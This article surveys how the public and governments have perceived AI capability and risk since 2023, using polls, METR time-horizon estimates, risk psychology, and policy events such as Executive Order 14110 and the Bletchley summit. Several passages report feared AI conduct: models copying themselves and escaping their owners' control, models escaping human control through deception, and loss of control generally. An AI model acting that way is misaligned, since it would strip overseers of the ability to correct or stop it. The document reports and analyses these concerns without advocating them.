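# How the public and governments have understood AI capability and danger since 2023

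## How capability, awareness and perceived danger are measured

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people know about AI systems, how they use them and how dangerous they think they are. The systems have changed a great deal since March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that could write essays, answer questions and produce computer code on request. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models at any given date frontier AI. They use "capability" to mean what a model can do when tested, which is separate from how many people use it. Most of the repeated polling on AI comes from the United States, so the long-run evidence is mainly about American adults. Britain has some repeated polling, and a few surveys cover many countries.

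Capability and public concern have not moved together. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has asked American adults six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists all six results. A convenient measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two hours. The horizons below are in minutes and come from METR (2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company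 Anthropic, is a lower bound that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026.

| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Time horizon of a model from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4 (March 2023): 3.5 minutes |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | – |
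| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | GPT-5 (August 2025): 214 minutes |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Claude Mythos Preview (on METR's list from May 2026): at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both the summer of 2023 and the summer of 2026. The one large jump in concern, of 14 points, came before August 2023, when GPT-4 could manage technical tasks of a few minutes. The mismatch between capability and concern may be real, or it may be partly due to the measures used, both of which have known faults.

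### What the time horizon captures

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time for a task. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023.

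A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so the horizon does not mean even odds on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can run unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most paid work, they are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR expects horizons on other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

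METR's estimates are also uncertain. Its estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480, but the same model scored 138 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimated ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its earlier figures, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Still, the growth is far too large to be explained by these problems. Even the bottom of GPT-5's interval is 17 times the top of GPT-4's (6.9 minutes), an increase that took less than two and a half years. These estimates measure competence at well-defined technical work and don't show how much harm that competence could do.

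### Four things that polls merge

A single answer to a pollster often mixes awareness, knowledge of what models can do, perceived danger and perceived usefulness.

Awareness means only that a person has heard of AI or of some event involving it. In June 2025, 47% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read a lot about AI. Pew introduced the question by describing AI as designed to learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, so someone thinking only of phone dictation could truthfully answer "a lot".

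Knowing about AI and using it can affect opinion in different ways. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) summarises a study by Lee and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. A rise in use is therefore poor evidence that knowledge, or the worry that may come with it, has also risen.

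A measure of perceived danger has to specify who is at risk. In a British survey of May 2023, 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% worried about their own current job. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) report this gap as a consistent pattern in their review of AI polls, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

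The main weakness of Pew's question as a measure of perceived danger is that the answers also depend on how useful people find AI. In effect, the question records whether people feel more excitement or more concern. Someone whose excitement and concern both doubled between 2023 and 2026 would give the same answer in both years. So would someone whose mild unease had turned into terror, because "more concerned than excited" has no degrees. The question also asks about AI "in daily life", which is more likely to bring chatbots to mind than the long technical tasks in METR's tests. A flat trend in the answers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that opinion has stayed the same.

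Answers to even a simple question about risk can be misread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw high risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. These respondents may fear that rivals will have a dangerous technology that their own side lacks. Or some may call AI "high risk" when they mean that it is consequential, as promising as it is dangerous. Because the survey measured opinion only once, its results cannot show which explanation is right.

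### Feelings, probabilities and rankings

Pollsters can ask how people feel about AI, how probable they think a disaster is, or which national problems matter most. The same person can seem alarmed on one of these questions and relaxed on another. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may be very concerned, since 5% is high for a catastrophe, yet she would appear unworried in a poll that reports how many people think a catastrophe is likely. She may well name prices, rather than AI, as the country's most important problem.

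Estimates of the probability of existential risk depend on the exact condition in the question and on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median audience member put the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went on unimpeded, at 50% before the event and 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. These people had chosen to attend, so their estimates can't be generalized to the population. A median of exactly 50% might also arise because many people had no idea. Those least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most, which suggests that they were unsure of their first answers. The same caution applies to the extinction polls of autumn 2026, which differ from one another.

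A ranking of national problems measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when no one prompts them about it. Because the ranking is relative, AI can fall when rising rents become a bigger concern, even if no one has become less worried about AI.

### Who answers, and to which words

Pew surveys a probability panel. It draws residential addresses at random across the country and invites people there to join, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, usually online, and the polling firm then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and similar traits. Weighting cannot correct for traits the firm does not measure. This is a particular concern in surveys about AI, because people who fill in web surveys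 for small rewards may be more comfortable with technology than other people.

Randomly recruited panels can also be unrepresentative, because few of the people invited end up taking part. In August 2024, Pew Research Center received answers from 5,410 of the 5,961 panel members it approached, or 91%. The response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pew must also weight its data and assume that the people who take part resemble those who do not, though random recruitment gives it a better starting point than an opt-in sample. Opt-in samples are less of a problem in survey experiments, where researchers show randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, although the effect might be larger or smaller in the whole population.

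Dreksler and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can produce very different survey results. The choice of answers offered can have the same effect. In October 2023, 48% of British respondents in one survey said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 38% said the opposite. In another British survey that year, 43% said the risks and benefits were equal. Neither result is wrong, but the difference between them doesn't show that opinion changed.

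Trend questions, which pollsters repeat in the same words at different dates, are more useful for measuring changes in opinion than many single polls, but few exist. Dreksler and colleagues built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and still knew of no comprehensive long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) also notes the shortage and lists two questions from the polling firm YouGov among the exceptions. One is about workers' worry that their jobs will be automated, and the other is about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

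In 2021, Pew's question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs"; since December 2022 it has used only "artificial intelligence (AI)". The 37% and 38% figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the 38% and 52% figures are. Pew has also changed how it surveys the panel, which was entirely online until June 2024 and has since included some telephone interviews.

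### When a change is larger than chance

Interviewing a sample instead of everyone brings sampling error, and one can estimate its size. In a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 0.71 percentage points for the 50% of June 2025, with 5,023 people, and 0.85 points for the 52% of June 2026, with 3,488 people. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 1.10 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.2 points. The observed change of 2 points is just within that margin.

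Weighting makes real samples less precise than the formula assumes. Pew Research Center gives margins of error of 1.6 points for 2025 and 1.8 for 2026, where the formula alone would give 1.4 and 1.7. Combining the published margins yields √(1.6² + 1.8²), or 2.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a gap of 2 between whole percentages could be anything from just over 1 to just under 3 before rounding. Concern may have risen slightly that year, but these two surveys cannot establish it.

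The rise from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) drew on a survey of 11,201 adults. Even if the December survey had reached only 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 14-point difference would be about 3 points. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if the December sample had fewer than 50 people. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld (2023) that the change was "a notable shift in public opinion".

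Pew's 2026 chart of the series is titled *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Concern has risen since 2021, but among adults as a whole it has barely changed since 2023. The rise among people aged 30 and over came mainly in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept climbing (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### The psychology of risk

Psychologists were studying why the public and technical experts disagree about what is dangerous long before anyone polled about chatbots. For *Rating the Risks*, Paul Slovic and two colleagues had students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and a group of experts rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, while the lay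 groups' ratings followed them only moderately. The students and the League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item, and the experts placed it much lower.

The lay groups' ratings reflected more than mistaken estimates of deaths. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from how much dread an item aroused, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, the disastrous year mattered most, and more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths in such a year.

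Statistical analysis reduced the nine characteristics in the study to two dimensions. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) explained them to a wide readership. "Dread" covers lack of control, potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. "Unknown" covers harms that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. AI could rank high on both because it is new, most of its users do not understand how it works, and some of the gravest warnings concern loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. But the two ratings could also diverge, since daily use makes a technology more familiar while each more capable model may give stronger grounds for dread.

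Slovic's work also showed that people who see high risk in a technology tend to see low benefit in it, and the reverse, a pattern that has held for many technologies. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) both use this pattern as a starting point for studying AI. The pattern is odd because actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since societies tend to ban what is very risky and of little use. The ability to do a week's programming unaided, for example, makes an AI model both more useful and potentially more dangerous.

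Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from one overall feeling about it, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. If they like it, they judge its risk low and its benefit high. In a first study, 54 Australian students rated 23 items, with about half of the students limited to 5.2 seconds per item. Time pressure leaves less room for weighing pros and cons, so it should strengthen the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. As predicted, the average correlation between risk and benefit ratings across people was more negative under time pressure (−0.37) than without it (−0.12).

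The second study is more relevant to AI. About 210 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each then read short texts on only one aspect (high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit) and rated everything again. People who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. When students read only about high benefits, such as nuclear power's independence from imported oil, average risk ratings fell for all three technologies. Texts about low benefits raised perceived risk for only one of the three.

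These averages come from noisy data. The texts shifted the judgement they were meant to shift in only half of the cases. In 45% of those cases the other judgement moved as predicted, and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the study with 1,552 American and British participants and stricter statistics. They confirmed the inverse effect, except that telling people a technology had little benefit did not change how risky they thought it was. They caution that neither study shows that feeling links the two judgements. People could instead infer one from the other without relying on feeling.

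### Three rival expectations

If people judge AI roughly as its testers do, they should see more danger as capability grows. Their concern should rise with the time horizon, and fastest since 2024, a period for which METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days. The people who know most about the models should also be the most worried. Pew's series fits these predictions poorly, but this is not decisive evidence against the idea, because people can hardly react to a change they have not noticed. A fairer test would be to tell people what current models can do and see whether their estimate of the danger rises.

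The affect heuristic suggests nearly the opposite. A more capable model is more useful to people, so they like it more, and because they like it more they see less danger in it. On this account, concern should fall as use spreads, and people who have good experiences with AI should worry less than they did before. If the exception that Efendic and colleagues found applies to AI, disappointment with its usefulness should not, by itself, make people more afraid of it.

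Alternatively, people may respond to events and public warnings, and hardly at all to capability itself. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern. It argues that people learn of hazards through psychological, social and cultural processes, which can amplify or weaken the perceived risk. If so, concern about AI should jump when there is major news, whatever that month's test results, and stay roughly level in between. A rise of 14 points in eight months followed by three flat years fits this pattern, but the pattern alone does not show which event caused the rise.

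A flat line does not rule out the other two accounts either. If capability raises dread and usefulness lowers it by a similar amount, overall dread stays the same, just as it would if neither had any effect. Telling these cases apart requires questions that measure danger and usefulness separately, surveys frequent enough to compare with dated events, and experiments that change only what people know about AI.

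## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first rise in alarm

Polls taken before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 provide a baseline for the jump in concern that Pew recorded in 2023. Since 2016, YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov (2023), only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022.

Two American polls from 2017 and 2018 seem to contradict each other. In 2017 the firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 Americans online, and half agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, asked 2,000 Americans about 15 possible global risks, and AI ranked near the bottom. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) lists both surveys. The wording probably explains most of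 the difference. Morning Consult asked whether people agreed with an alarming statement, and people often agree with statements they have never thought about, whereas GovAI asked about AI alongside other dangers.

People who expected powerful AI did not necessarily fear it. The median respondent in GovAI's survey saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. 34% expected such machines to turn out badly for humanity, 26% expected them to turn out well, and the rest were neutral or didn't know. In a 2021 Morning Consult survey for the Stevens Institute of Technology, 48% thought the positives of wider AI use outweighed the negatives and 29% thought the reverse, but 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable.

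### What happened between the surveys

By February 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, according to the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation that surveys attitudes to AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, so that researchers could better understand existing models. More than 33,700 people signed it, but no major company paused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for over two decades, replied within days that the letter understated the problem. He expected that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth.

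On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not call for any particular action from these companies, which made it easier for their leaders to sign.

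### When concern rose

Few pollsters repeated a question in the same words during those months. Monmouth University, YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities each repeated at least one, and their results show roughly when opinion changed. The American figures below come from AI Impacts and the British ones from YouGov.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI as a threat to human existence (Monmouth, US) | 44% (2015) | 55% (January 2023) |
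| AI will do more harm than good (Monmouth, US) | 42% (2015) | 41% (January 2023) |
| Robots or AI among the likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, Britain) | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (about May 2023) |
| AI that writes text is good for society (YouGov, US) | 13% (January 2023) | 19% (May 2023) |
| Worry about AI in daily life "a fair amount" or more (Rethink Priorities, US) | 29% (April 2023) | 32% (June 2023) |
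| Support a six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov, US) | 58% (April 2023) | 58% (August 2023) |
| Think first of risks to human survival when AI comes up (YouGov, Britain) | 17% (May 2023) | 18% (November 2023) |

Monmouth telephoned 805 Americans at the end of January 2023 and found that 60% had heard of ChatGPT or something like it. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was almost the same as in 2015. More people worried that AI threatened human existence than in 2015, but that increase could have happened at any point in the eight years.

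From April onwards the answers barely moved. Rethink Priorities found a rise of only 3 points between its two surveys, even though the extinction statement came out and made headlines between them. Each survey had about 2,400 respondents, so the rise is only just outside the margin of error. If answers to these questions changed in step with answers to Pew's, much of the American rise happened between February and early April 2023, when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out. This is a guess, because the surveys put different questions to different samples, and concern on Pew's question may have risen at another time. In Britain the rise had probably ended by May, because YouGov's survey of attitudes to AI found hardly any change on any question over the following six months.

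None of these surveys can show which event caused the rise. Pew measured opinion before and after all the events, and YouGov's two British readings on extinction are 15 months apart. Weekly polls would have helped, but the events also depended on one another. The Future of Life Institute wrote its letter in response to the newest models, and newspapers gave the warnings space partly because so many readers had just tried ChatGPT. Someone who became worried that April may have been reacting to the chatbot, to the letter, or to learning that experts were frightened of a program she used. To separate these causes, pollsters would have had to question the same people repeatedly and record what each had used and read.

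Americans seem to have become more worried about AI in general while growing slightly fonder of the chatbots they could try. Between January and May, the share who called AI that writes text good for society rose by 6 points, more than chance would explain, and the share who called it bad hardly changed (36% and 34%).

### What the polls of 2023 asked

YouGov's British figure of 17% is the share of people who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, not the share who expected extinction. AI was the only cause to gain since February 2022, but it remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). About one Briton in ten thought a human extinction event likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before. But the share who wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44%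 in 2022 and 64% in 2023. As many people wanted such plans for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, and far more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%).

In the United States, the most widely quoted figures came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank Daniel Colson founded to advocate policies against catastrophic risks from AI. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023 and published the results when it launched in August. In the announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, AIPI openly says it wants to shape public opinion and put pressure on lawmakers.

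AIPI reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event (its opening line has 83%) and that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. AI Impacts lists the full answers, which are milder. The 86% combines 28% who thought an accidental catastrophe extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% only somewhat likely. The 76% appears to come from a question about concern, to which 24% answered "extremely", 19% "very" and 33% "somewhat". AIPI was wrong to present this as the share who believed in the threat, because people can be somewhat concerned about a threat without expecting it.

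AIPI also reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts' list gives 12% for speeding up and attributes the 8% to another question, where 82% preferred to go "slowly and deliberately" after reading short arguments. Both versions show a large majority for caution, but its size depends on the answers offered. When the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,052 Americans in March 2023, it included the option of continuing at around the same pace, which 39% chose. Another 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. Four months of news may explain some of the gap between 33% and 72%, but the middle option probably explains more, since support for a pause hardly changed between April and August.

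The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey also included a middle answer in its question about the pace of AI development. Among American adults, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. The 2023 survey had 1,169 responses, according to AI Impacts, and the institute added a supplement that year on AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-two percent of respondents were concerned that AI might end the human race.

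Support for restrictions was higher than concern. Among respondents, 69% supported a six-month pause, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. The Sentience Institute concludes that the public may be more open to disruptive measures than people commonly assume.

That conclusion should be discounted somewhat. When the institute asked whether people supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they did, but when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. These add up to 108%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they see. Many respondents also supported banning things that few can have considered before, such as robot-human hybrids (72%). The survey defined none of its terms, so it is hard to know what people thought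 they were banning. The median respondent expected AGI within two years and superintelligence, usually understood as AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, within five. When Public First asked simply about "banning new research into AI", 24% thought it a good idea and 48% a bad one.

Three pollsters asked Americans that summer whether they agreed with the extinction statement itself, and each found that a majority did. In early June, 55% of YouGov's sample of 2,000 and 59% of Rethink Priorities' sample of 2,407 agreed, as did 70% of respondents in AIPI's July poll. AIPI surveyed voters, while the other two surveyed adults in general, and its questionnaire contained many short arguments about AI, which may have influenced the answers.

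People's agreement that extinction risk deserves priority is weak evidence of how probable they think extinction is. In March the median respondent to Public First's survey put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction in the next hundred years at 1%. In June the median in Rethink Priorities' survey was 15% for extinction by 2100. The surveys were less than three months apart, so the difference probably comes more from the questions than from a change of opinion. Public First offered six possible answers, of which 1% was the third lowest, and people with no firm view tend to choose something near the middle of a list.

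### How little people thought about it

Most people who agreed with these warnings gave AI little thought. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 71% of Americans said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Just 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction when given five threats and the option of naming another. AI ranked 13th of 16 issues in a Fox News poll of registered voters, although 56% were extremely or very concerned about it. Even AIPI acknowledged that AI was less salient than other political issues, which it attributed to AI's effects still being moderate.

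YouGov polled Britons again in November 2023, after months of headlines about human extinction and as world leaders gathered for a summit on AI safety. Only 18% said they first thought of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% first thought of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society. Because that question mentioned AI, the answers don't show how AI ranked against issues such as rents or hospitals. About half said they had little or no understanding of AI and the issues around it, and no more than 7% claimed a great deal.

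### Local officials in the United States

Elected officials might have reacted differently from the public, since some would have to make decisions about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that used the same questions, one of 524 officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and one of 504 in May and June 2023. The sample did not include state or federal politicians.

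| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative or very negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive or very positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI should be regulated (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error on a change is about 6 points, so the overall shifts of 15 to 20 points are well beyond chance. Officials had been evenly divided about the long-run effects of AI but became pessimistic by more than two to one. Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points and Democratic support by 9, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

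The published percentages for individual harms and benefits combine the two years, so they don't show which fears grew. Officials most often expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and more political polarisation (59%) between 2025 and 2050, and 53% expected threats to American democracy. In their own communities, 48% thought AI would reduce jobs, 17% thought it would add them, and 63% expected mental health to get worse. Many also expected benefits, with 62% saying AI would be good for American innovation and 51% saying it would improve transport and infrastructure. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict or war between great powers.

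Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI. They disagreed more about what government should do, and Democrats were more favourable to nearly every kind of intervention. Still, 80% of the whole sample thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country, 76% favoured retraining for workers, and 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair before people use them. The exception was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which 58% opposed and 24% favoured.

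Thirty percent of officials thought they were likely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 57% thought it unlikely. If they had to decide at the time of the survey, 52% would have felt inadequately informed and 30% adequately informed. Their growing support for regulation therefore can't have come mainly from confidence that they understood the technology.

Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences between their two surveys, and the second was under way when the extinction statement appeared. They still expect support for regulation to jump again as AI advances, but they base that forecast on a single jump. Pew's figures for the public provide little evidence for it, since concern stayed level over the next three years while AI progressed much faster, although support for regulation could follow a different pattern.

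### How Congress learned what models could do

In early 2023, most governments had no laboratory of their own for testing frontier models, so they had to rely on companies, outside experts and published research.

The best-known US hearing on AI in 2023 took place on 16 May, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened it by playing an AI-generated copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had drafted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that he worried about models manipulating voters through personal conversations. He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models after tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers and escaping their owners' control. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI methods, stressed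 how unreliable the models were and asked for independent scientists to check them. The senators had heard voice cloning demonstrated, but they had to rely on the witnesses' judgement about the larger dangers.

Between September and December, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. At the first, senators heard from Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, as well as union leaders and civil rights advocates. Later meetings covered subjects including work, elections, privacy, national security and catastrophic risk. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills about AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislatures were quicker, enacting 14 of the 191 AI bills introduced there that year, mostly on specific matters such as faked political advertising (Hatz and colleagues).

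### The British paper on capabilities

The UK government published the fullest official account of what the models could do in late October 2023. The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, was meant to prepare delegates for the summit a week later. Officials drew on sources that included intelligence assessments, according to the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, and eight outside experts commented on the draft. The paper carried a notice that it did not represent government policy.

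Its description of current models was fairly sober. They could converse fluently, write working code from plain instructions, score highly in school and undergraduate exams, and translate or summarise long texts. They also stated falsehoods with confidence, became less reliable over long tasks and did worse when someone reworded a familiar question. AI agents, which combine a model with software that lets it carry out a plan step by step, failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops. METR later estimated that GPT-4 could manage technical tasks of only a few minutes, which fits this description well.

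Officials expected rapid progress to continue for several years. Developers had increased the computing used to train leading systems by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and better algorithms were roughly halving the computing needed for a given result each year. More computing and data make a model predictably better at guessing the next word of a text, which is what developers train it to do, but nobody could reliably predict which practical abilities would follow. The UK government also warned that users often discovered abilities that tests before release had missed, and that inexpensive additions after training, such as better prompts and tools, could make a model more capable. Officials thought that general-purpose agents might arrive "in the not too distant future", but noted that experts disagreed. An accompanying paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*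 (2023), expected that only the few companies with enough resources would build the most capable models in the short term.

The discussion paper's passage about loss of control was more guarded than the extinction statement. It called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Many experts thought that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results, while others doubted that anyone would ever build agents capable enough. A catastrophe would also require AI systems to be given, or to seize, some control over something important, such as military or financial systems.

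### Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley summit

In July 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise, among other things, that they would test their models' security before release. In an Ipsos poll of 1,000 Americans that month, 71% wanted Congress to turn those promises into law. President Joe Biden partly met that demand with Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October. The order covered privacy, civil rights and workers as well as safety, but its main rule for frontier AI was a reporting requirement.

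A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, the protection of the model against theft and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

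The threshold was meant for future models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the reporting threshold. The order described the abilities its drafters feared in such models: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a rough guide to capability. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, as British officials estimated, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁵, three years later. A fixed threshold would therefore let increasingly capable models go unreported. The order allowed for this by directing the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold as needed.

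Two days after Biden signed it, representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood these capabilities.

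The declaration does not mention extinction and gives no evidence or dates for its claims about future models. It did not require any country to pass specific rules. The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety tests, and they expected frontier AI companies to take particular responsibility for safety. The declaration mattered mainly because rival governments publicly accepted, within a year of ChatGPT's release, that general-purpose AI might cause a catastrophe.

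### Who set the agenda

Critics objected that AI companies and people worried about extinction had decided which dangers governments looked at. YouGov reported during the summit that the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, had warned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, not to neglect the "here and now" threats to people's jobs. The TUC was also among more than 100 organisations and individuals who complained in an open letter that the summit focused on remote risks and marginalised the workers and communities AI already affected.

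Plenty of evidence supported the complaint. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, and one of them was the main witness at the Senate hearing. Company representatives also took part in the Bletchley discussions, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). These companies could benefit from licensing rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and from a belief that their products would soon be enormously powerful. The public also had different priorities. Britons thought first of jobs and society, and local American officials most often expected surveillance. Even in AIPI's poll, which offered seven possible risks, voters were most concerned about criminals using AI to hack their personal data (81%).

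Defenders of the summit could reply that governments had not ignored present harms. The Bletchley Declaration listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the problems to address and called them all critically important. The British paper covered social harms and misuse as well as loss of control, and acknowledged that some experts considered the risks overstated. One of its reviewers, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is a well-known sceptic of exaggerated claims about AI. Governments also needed the companies to attend, since no one else knew what their unreleased models could do.

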